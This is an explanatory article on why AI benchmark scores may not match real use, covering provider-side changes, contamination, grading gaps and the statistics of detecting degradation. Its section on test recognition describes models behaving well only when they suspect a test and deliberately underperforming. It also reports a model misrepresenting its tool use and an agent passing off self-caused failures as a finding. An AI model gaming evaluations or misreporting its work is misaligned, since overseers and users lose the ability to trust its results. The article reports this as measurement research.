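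### What counts as degrading a model?

When users complain that a model has become worse, providers often reply that the model hasn't changed. In its account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", and added that the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected. Developers who used the API therefore knew to look elsewhere for the cause of any problems. The statement also ruled out the popular theory that Anthropic had secretly replaced the model with a cheaper version.

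But it didn't settle the complaint. People who subscribe to Claude Code pay for a working coding tool, and for several weeks they got a worse one. Editor J argues the same about both companies, saying that if the product people use every day looks worse, that is the real performance, whatever the state of the API. The providers' own conduct supports the users, since companies don't usually compensate customers who received what they paid for. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23, and Sottiaux promised the same after the GPT-5.5 problems in May.

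A provider can fairly answer that some users will dislike almost any change. Medium effort gave users faster replies and let them do more within their usage limits, and they could still select high effort. If every setting that lowers some benchmark score counts as degradation, a provider could never offer a faster default. This defence works best when the provider announces the change and lets users reverse it, as Anthropic did with the effort setting. It doesn't apply to the deletion bug, which nobody chose and users couldn't switch off.

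Intention is a poor test, because the deletion bug was an accident and still did real damage. Fable's hidden limits were deliberate and came less than two months after Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. "Intentionally degraded" is an accurate description for the affected requests, though Anthropic could reply that the limits were a safety measure and that it had disclosed them in the system card.

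Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* finds Fable's visible fallbacks frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and treats the hidden limits as the damaging part. A user who knows that Opus answered can rephrase the question, switch models or cancel the subscription, while one who doesn't know may keep paying for a capability they aren't receiving.

Most users want to know whether they are getting worse results, and a provider therefore can't answer them just by saying that the weights are unchanged. It can answer them only by testing the whole product under the settings that customers have.

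### What a dated model name guarantees

A dated name such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 should keep a developer on the same weights after an update. This matters because new weights can change a program's results in ways that no setting will undo. Reported scores don't always come with a dated name. OpenAI notes that it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, so the older models' scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

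A model's name doesn't identify the full configuration, because a product can keep the same snapshot but change its system prompt, default effort or memory rules, as Claude Code did. The chosen model also may not answer every request. Fable can fall back to another model, and Anthropic also lets Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity requests.

The safety classifiers around a snapshot can also change, as Anthropic warns. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its own apps and API, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. In the meantime, Fable could have answered a biology question on one service and refused it on another. This is why *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes any score measured with active classifiers as "a moving target". A score measured without them would be more stable, but it would describe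 a version the public can't use.

Developers can check for some of these changes by comparing the model name in each response with the name they requested. The Codex user discovered GPT-5.2 this way. The check wouldn't have revealed Fable's hidden limits or the Claude Code problems, because the requested model produced the answers in both cases. For the Claude Code problems, a tester would also have needed to record the version of Claude Code, because Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101 and removed the length limits in version 2.1.116.

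## Do benchmark results carry over to users' own requests?

A model may succeed less often on users' own requests than on a benchmark, even when a rerun of the benchmark gives exactly the reported score. This can happen when the benchmark's questions differ from users' requests, or when its marking differs from how users judge answers.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmark questions are public. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it was trained on, so a model that has seen a question with its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Seeing a close copy of the question can have the same effect.

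Leaked questions push the score up. If a model would normally get a share p of the questions right, but a share c of them leaked and it gets those right with probability m, its score is

(1 − c)p + cm.

Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly, but 10% of a benchmark's questions and answers leaked into its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. It will score 72.5% on the benchmark, 2.5 points higher than a user would see on new questions of the same kind. Rerunning the benchmark gives 72.5% again, because the leaked answers are in the model's weights.

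One way to test for the effect is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, did this for GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 occupations. Four of the five models Mercor lists scored between 84.5% and 86.0% on the public tasks and between 57.8% and 62.9% on the extended version, a drop of 23 to 27 points. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, fell only from 78.6% to 65.3% and moved from last place to first.

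Mercor doesn't explain its method on the leaderboard, and it has an interest in showing that public tests are unreliable. The new tasks may be harder, which could explain the drop in scores but wouldn't easily explain the change in Fable's rank by itself. Different grading or Fable's safety fallbacks might explain that change. If the new tasks are at least as hard as the old ones and the grading is the same, the effect of leaked questions is at most the size of the drop and could be far smaller.

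Answers can also become available after a benchmark's release. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Keeping the questions private prevents most direct leaks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, published only ten of the 240 freelance projects in their benchmark. But a developer can still train a model on tasks that resemble a private test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to preparing a student for one particular exam. The model does improve at that kind of task, but its score is then a weaker guide to how well it does other kinds.

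### Vague requests and long conversations

A benchmark question normally contains everything needed to answer it, but users often leave out details and add them when they see that the model has misunderstood. To measure how much this hurts performance, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split benchmark questions into pieces in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

In one of their questions, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one fact at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours. It may then keep that answer even after the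 user mentions the melting.

The researchers split questions into pieces, using 90 to 120 questions for each of six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The models averaged 90% when they got the whole question at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. The score dropped even in conversations with only two turns. The conversations also gave the models an advantage, because a model could make several attempts in a conversation but only one in the single-message version. Each conversation continued until the model gave a right answer or the user ran out of facts.

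Models did worse when a task was spread over a conversation than when it was given in a single message, mostly because their results became less consistent. Their best results were only slightly worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst results was much larger. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, guess at missing details, and then rely on their own earlier mistakes.

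The study's use of simulated users is a weakness. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because their simulated user always supplied all the necessary facts and rarely wandered off the subject. But it only revealed the next fact, while a real user can point out a wrong answer, which could make real conversations go better. The study doesn't show which difference matters more.

The models it tested are now old, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still did worse over several turns a year later. They trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, to give the same answers to a request split across a conversation as to the complete request. The trained models kept 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

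Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the task but misread what users want. The earlier results fit that view, since the same models succeed when the request is complete. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one and put the full request in the first message.

Benchmark scores overstate how well a model performs for people who explain their needs bit by bit. They can understate it for people who check a draft and ask for corrections, because most benchmarks give the model no feedback.

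### Work that passes the test but not the reader

Checking work by hand is slow, so many benchmarks grade it with a program. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and runs software tests on its fix. In practice, the project's maintainers read a proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each one.

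The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the benchmark score. But METR had also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate became 50%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 points below the benchmark score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

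Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The result shows that a user who read a 60% score as "60% of fixes are ready to use" would have been badly wrong, but not that the models were incapable of acceptable work. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the style failures, and notes that a human programmer would normally get to revise a rejected change. Newer models may do better.

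Automatic tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific solution and reject others that work. METR looked for valid fixes among changes that had failed the tests and found them for only one of 27 problems. On this benchmark, at least, the tests' errors mostly made the score too high.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't solve the problem, because it can pass work that human judges reject. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the finished files and decides whether a client would accept them. Its makers adjusted it to agree with human judges on four older models, which had completed about 3.3% of projects. On two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared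 with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice these flaws, and current language models are still weak at operating 3D software. The automated judge still ranked the language models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

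Partial credit can also mislead users. Hong and colleagues tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

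### When a model recognises a test

Benchmark prompts often look like tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript of its own work came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's original reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, or that it was thinking about oversight more generally. The table shows how often they found each.

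| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned a behaviour test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, coding | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
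| AIME, mathematics | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model's explanations mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. While working on a task, the model thought about being tested much less often than it recognised a test when asked.

Recognizing a test probably has little effect on a model's score in ordinary mathematics, because the model still has to solve the problem. It matters more for safety tests, where a model can get a good result by behaving well whenever it suspects a test. If a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a test in half of the test cases, the measured rate will be 5%, which makes the model look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model could deliberately do badly, and its score would then understate its abilities.

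OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Training can increase this awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, compares two versions of a model from the same training run. The earlier version showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases and the later one in 20.6%.

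One reason benchmark results can fail to carry over to users' own requests may be that developers train models on situations much like those in the tests. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case at Anthropic in which one set of artificial scenarios for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios from its training. Over the later stages of training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80%. Good behaviour on those scenarios is weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

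### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid both artificial questions and obvious tests by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user's message. They have the unreleased model write the next reply, and a grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. They use the share of replies with each fault to forecast how often it will happen after release. Once the model is in use, they run the same checks on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

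OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. Its forecasts of how often a fault would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the conversations replayed for the simulation as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

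The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. It involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. The researchers estimate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

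OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were a poorer guide to real use than the replayed conversations. When the rate of a fault changed by at least half between models, the usual tests predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, close to chance, while the replays did so in 12 of 13. Overall, though, the replays did only about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The replays were better mainly when the change was large.

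OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues explain that they updated their method after the model's release, then fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

The method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still need difficult prompts to look for rare and serious failures. The main study also left out API customers, businesses on ChatGPT Enterprise, and conversations with attached files. Requests that involve tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model might do damage if it acted on live systems. For coding tasks, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

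Outsiders can use the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

These forecasts cover misbehaviour and don't show how often the model gives users a correct or useful answer. Answer quality is harder to measure on real traffic, because the grader would need to know the right answer to every request. A company that replays its own past requests can judge the answers more easily, since its staff know what a good answer looks like.

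### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index shows that success on benchmarks may not carry over to paid work, and that this can change quickly. Its 240 projects, which include product design, architecture, video and data analysis, took professionals an average of 29 hours each. Human judges compare the model's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

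Even tests of realistic work gave very different results. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval score is the share of tasks on which experts judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index leans towards projects with visual results, which were harder for models. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that models reached the level of experts on GDPval while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

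The first results on the index were probably too low. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents had only an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. In later tests the agents had more time and software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the poor setup was not the main problem. In July 2026, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise the work, Fable 5 completed 15.8%.

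By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That page also gives scores for three other models, and a selection shows how well other benchmarks match the index:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench (business tasks) | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 51.4% | 49.1% | 74.2% |
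| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 65.6% |

The four models rank in the same order on the business and coding tests as on the freelance-project index, although Opus 5.5 and Astra are only about one project apart on the index. Astra ranks last on the exam. The size of a lead carries over less well than the ranking. Fable 5.2 is less than 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 in coding but completes nearly twice as many freelance projects. Four models are a small sample, and Anthropic chose which benchmarks to show.

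Other evidence suggests that scores are a good guide to which model is more useful. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects, so a model that leads on several will probably do well on a new task. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the index, GDPval and a similar test to come with gains in real usefulness, though more for separate tasks than for whole jobs.

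A score is a much poorer guide to how often the model will succeed on a particular user's work. Even 41.3% isn't the share of all freelance work that Fable 5.2 can do, because the index covers only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork and leaves out projects that need discussion with the client. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. But Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

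## How many requests does it take to detect a gap?

A tester who compares two runs of a 198-question benchmark can reliably detect a drop of about 12 points, but will miss a 3-point drop about nine times in ten. Detecting a 3-point drop can take thousands of requests, and detecting a fault that affects fewer than one request in a hundred can take hundreds of thousands. Careful test design can reduce these numbers a lot.

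### The margin of error

If a model answers each of n independent questions correctly with probability p, the *standard error* of its score, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so at a score of 77% the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points. The observed score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is about 6 points either way, from 71% to 83%. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

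The calculation assumes that the observed score follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that with fewer than a few hundred questions, this assumption usually makes error bars far too small. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems on AIME 2025, the calculated standard error is zero, as if the model could never fail. The problem is minor for a score of 77% on 198 questions, where the simple formula gives an interval of 71.1% to 82.9% and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 70.7% to 82.3%.

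### What repeated runs remove

Chance affects a score in two ways. The model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, and the benchmark's makers might have happened to pick easier or harder questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let V_q be the variance of the model's success rate from one question to another, V_a the average variance of its marks on a single question, and K the number of attempts at each question. The standard error is then

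√((V_q + V_a / K) / n).

More attempts shrink only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, so V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. The table shows the resulting 95% margins, in points, for a benchmark of 198 questions.

| Attempts per question | Margin for similar questions in general | Margin for these 198 questions |
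|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 |

After the first few attempts at each question, further attempts add little to an estimate of how good the model is at science questions in general, which needs more questions. They can still shrink the margin of error for its accuracy on these 198 questions as far as the budget allows. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* notes that the simple formula gives too wide an interval for accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider pool.

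When a customer reruns the benchmark behind a reported score, both scores use the same questions, so only run-to-run variation can produce a false gap. If both sides made eight attempts per question, the margin of error on the gap in this example is 2.8 points (2.0 × √2). With 32 attempts per question, it is 1.4 points.

The customer can't reduce the noise in the developer's score. If the developer ran the benchmark once and the customer runs it 32 times, the margin is still 5.8 points, and nearly all of it comes from the developer's single run.

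Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. The model at the new temperature is a different configuration and may have a different average score. Lowering the temperature can also turn noise that repetition would remove into variance between questions, which repetition can't remove. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it is always right at zero, and if it answers correctly 40% of the time, it becomes always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

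### Comparing question by question

A tester who has the result for each question, not just the totals, can compare two runs more precisely. Suppose a reference run scores 80.0% on 1,000 questions and a new run scores 78.0% on the same questions. If the tester treats the runs as two separate samples, the scores differ by only 1.1 standard errors, and a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

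Now suppose the runs disagree on 100 questions, with only the reference right on 60 and only the new run right on 40. The 900 questions with the same result in both runs don't show which run is better. If nothing had changed, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either run, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses is 2.8%, so the same data now give fairly good evidence of a drop.

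This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply it to faster or smaller versions of language models. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of 2.2 when accuracy is about 50% and the two models disagree on 10% of questions.

The tests used up to 25,282 questions. Storing an 8-billion-weight Llama model's KV cache in 8 bits and computing attention at that precision lowered its score by 0.79 points. A drop that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. On a 70-billion-weight model, the drop was only 0.29 points, but the method still detected it. A drop of that size would occur by chance 2.5% of the time.

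The researchers also made four changes that should be harmless, such as rerunning the same command or using another type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks flipped, about equally from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the test flagged none of the changes. In one quantized version, 8.7% of the marks flipped with no loss of accuracy, so a count of changed answers isn't evidence that a model has become worse.

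Pairing and repetition together can detect smaller gaps than either can alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the smallest significant difference between a typical pair of models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. The difference is 11 points with single runs and no pairing, 8 points with either pairing or averaging over many attempts, and between 2 and 4 points with both.

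Questions that never flip between right and wrong add requests but no information. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, at a temperature of 0.3, and found that it always passed or always failed nearly half of them. The rest contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two quantized versions produced. Dropping the stable questions nearly halves the number of requests, but the score is then no longer comparable with the reported one. The shortened test may also miss other kinds of fault. If a server cuts off long answers, for example, the model will fail questions it would otherwise always get right, so a tester looking for serving faults should keep some of these questions.

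Outsiders often can't compare results question by question because the developer has published only a total score. They then need another reference, such as the developer's own API, the published weights running on trusted hardware, or results they saved earlier.

### How many requests a given drop needs

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real drop. Researchers usually accept a false alarm rate of 5% and aim for a *power* of 80%, meaning that the test detects a real drop of the chosen size four times in five.

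To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of requests in each group gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 80% to 77%, that is 7.84 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 requests each to the reference and the service under test. Detecting a drop one third as large takes about nine times as many requests, so a fall from 80% to 79% needs about 25,600 in each group. If the tester already knows the reference score almost exactly, only the service needs testing, and a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 1,400 requests in total.

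In a question-by-question comparison, the number of questions depends mainly on f, the share of questions on which the two runs disagree:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the runs disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 questions. The reduction depends on how consistent the model is. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its runs would disagree on 32% of questions, and the tester would again need about 2,800.

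Miller gives a more general formula that also allows for repeated attempts. With 198 questions and made-up but plausible variances, a paired test with 80% power can detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points with ten. The calculation treats the questions as a sample from a wider pool, so it is stricter than necessary for checking only whether a score on those 198 questions has fallen.

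### Rare faults

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect a rare fault. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on healthy servers and 40% accurate on faulty ones. These accuracies are invented, but the shares of affected requests in the table are the initial share and the worst hourly share from Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025.

| Requests reaching a faulty server | Average accuracy | Drop | Requests needed in each group |
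|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 73.6% | 6.4 points | about 680 |
| 0.8% | 79.68% | 0.32 points | about 246,000 |

The fault is 20 times rarer in the second row, but detecting it takes more than 360 times as many requests. A group of 246,000 requests is equivalent to running GPQA-Diamond more than 1,200 times. No customer would do that, and a provider could hardly do it after every update.

Looking for a visible symptom can take far fewer requests than measuring accuracy. If every faulty answer contained stray Thai characters and no healthy answer did, a single answer with those characters would reveal the fault. If a fault affects a fraction r of answers, the chance of not seeing it in n independent requests is (1 − r)^n. At a rate of 0.8%, this chance falls to 5% after about 370 requests. Comparing whole outputs, instead of marking each one right or wrong, can also reveal changes that barely affect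 accuracy.

The same calculation gives an upper limit for a failure that has never appeared. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, the limit is

r ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 requests without an invalid tool call, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A customer who makes a million calls a day could still see up to about 3,000 failures a day. By the same rule, the model that solved all 30 AIME problems could fail on up to about 10% of similar problems.

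### Requests that share a server

These calculations all assume that requests are independent. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, most requests in a session go to the same server and are affected by the same faults, so a tester learns much less from the hundredth request than from the first.

The *design effect* measures the loss. If requests come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group, the variance of the average is larger than for independent requests by a factor of

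1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the example with 16% faulty requests, differences between servers account for about 11% of the total variance, so ρ is 0.11. Suppose a tester sends the 680 requests in 20 sessions of 34, and each session stays on one server. The design effect is about 4.6, so the 680 requests provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones. If all 680 go through one session, there is an 84% chance that its server is healthy. In that case the tester will find no gap, no matter how many more requests they send in that session.

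Shared servers can also cause false alarms. If a tester's only session reaches a healthy server on Monday and a faulty one on Tuesday, accuracy will seem to drop sharply overnight, though the provider has changed nothing. Opening a new session for each request reduces the problem if the service assigns servers by session. If it assigns them by account, the tester needs several accounts, perhaps those of colleagues.

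Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

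The loss depends on how similar the questions are. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 random tasks. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test called DROP but raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H. Grouping matters less when a tester compares two runs on the same questions, since a template that is hard in one run is equally hard in the other. It still matters if a fault affects one kind of question, because the related questions then fail together.

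### Testing every day

A customer who suspects a decline may test the service daily. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests of an unchanged model is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Checking more benchmarks or models, or using more statistical tests, also raises the chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues, for example, flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%, and they acknowledge that this could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

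The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each may raise a false alarm only 0.17% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm just below 5%. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.14, and each test needs roughly twice as many requests. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% on any one day then takes about 5,900 requests in each group.

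A tester who keeps adding new data to the old and checking the total each day will still get a false alarm eventually. False alarms are less frequent than with separate tests because the daily tests overlap. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary significance test requires a sample size fixed in advance, and that looking early invalidates it. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed models therefore need methods that stay valid however often someone looks.

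### Betting on a decline

One such method treats the test as a series of fair bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and sends each question to both the reference and the service. The money grows by 20% if only the reference is right, shrinks by 20% if only the service is right, and otherwise stays the same.

If the service is as good as the reference, gains and losses are equally likely, and no bet has a positive expected profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check the total after every question and report a decline as soon as it reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the test runs.

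In the earlier example of 60 losses and 40 gains for the service, the tester would have

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ = $7.49,

which is not enough for an alarm. If the service kept declining in the same proportion, the money would pass $20 after about 150 disagreements, or 1,500 questions. McNemar's test found the drop significant after 1,000, but only because the tester had chosen that number in advance. The extra 500 questions are the price of being able to look at any time. With a larger drop, the tester can stop much sooner.

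*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible version. It works with any score between 0 and 1, and a small neural network learns from earlier rounds how to bet on the next. The tester can set a tolerance so small changes don't trigger an alarm. In one experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from copies of three small models and tested the copies for toxic answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, the method detected the change in even the least altered Llama versions almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

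The bets are fair only if each one uses a new answer from the reference as well as from the service. If the tester saves one set of reference answers and reuses it every day, any question that the reference got right by luck will tend to look like a decline each time. A tester who will not be able to keep querying the reference should collect a large stock of its answers at the start and use each one only once.

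The simple version also reacts slowly after a long healthy period. After 100 disagreements split evenly, the $1 has shrunk to 13 cents, and the same decline would take about 2,500 questions to detect instead of 1,500. The tester can restart at $1 every month, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. Xie describes *change-point detection*, a family of methods for detecting changes that begin at an unknown time. With these methods, a tester who wants a quicker response has to accept more frequent false alarms.

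### A protocol for a small team

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends many of the basic precautions: a power analysis, several attempts per question, small trial runs and full records. It also advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores to check whether the model is being served badly.

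That check is useful for finding gross errors, but the guidance suggests an exploratory set of only about two to five items. With five questions, a model working properly at 80% accuracy gets three or fewer right 26% of the time, and a badly degraded one at 40% accuracy gets three or more right 32% of the time. A team that wants to detect a 3-point drop could take the following steps.

1. **Decide what to test.** Write down the endpoint, the reference, the smallest drop that would matter, the false alarm rate and the number of requests before seeing any results. Choose questions that a program can mark and that resemble the team's own work, or use the original benchmark if the aim is to check the reported score.
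2. **Match the configuration.** Use the same settings as the reference score. Record them with the model name, provider, date and version of the test program, and keep every full response.
3. **Run a small trial.** Send about 100 questions to the reference twice and to the service once. Look for empty replies, answers that stop early, invalid tool calls and unusually short outputs. Fix any mistakes in the test program now, and leave these questions out of the final analysis.
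4. **Calculate the sample size.** The two reference runs show how often the model disagrees with itself. At 10%, a 3-point drop needs about 870 questions, and at 20%, about 1,740. If the team can't afford that many, it should settle for detecting a larger drop or not run the test.
5. **Spread out the requests.** Send each question to the reference and the service at about the same time, in random order, with a new session for each request. Cover several days and both busy and quiet hours.
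6. **Separate failures from wrong answers.** Retry failed requests by a fixed rule and report how many never succeeded. Don't retry a wrong answer.
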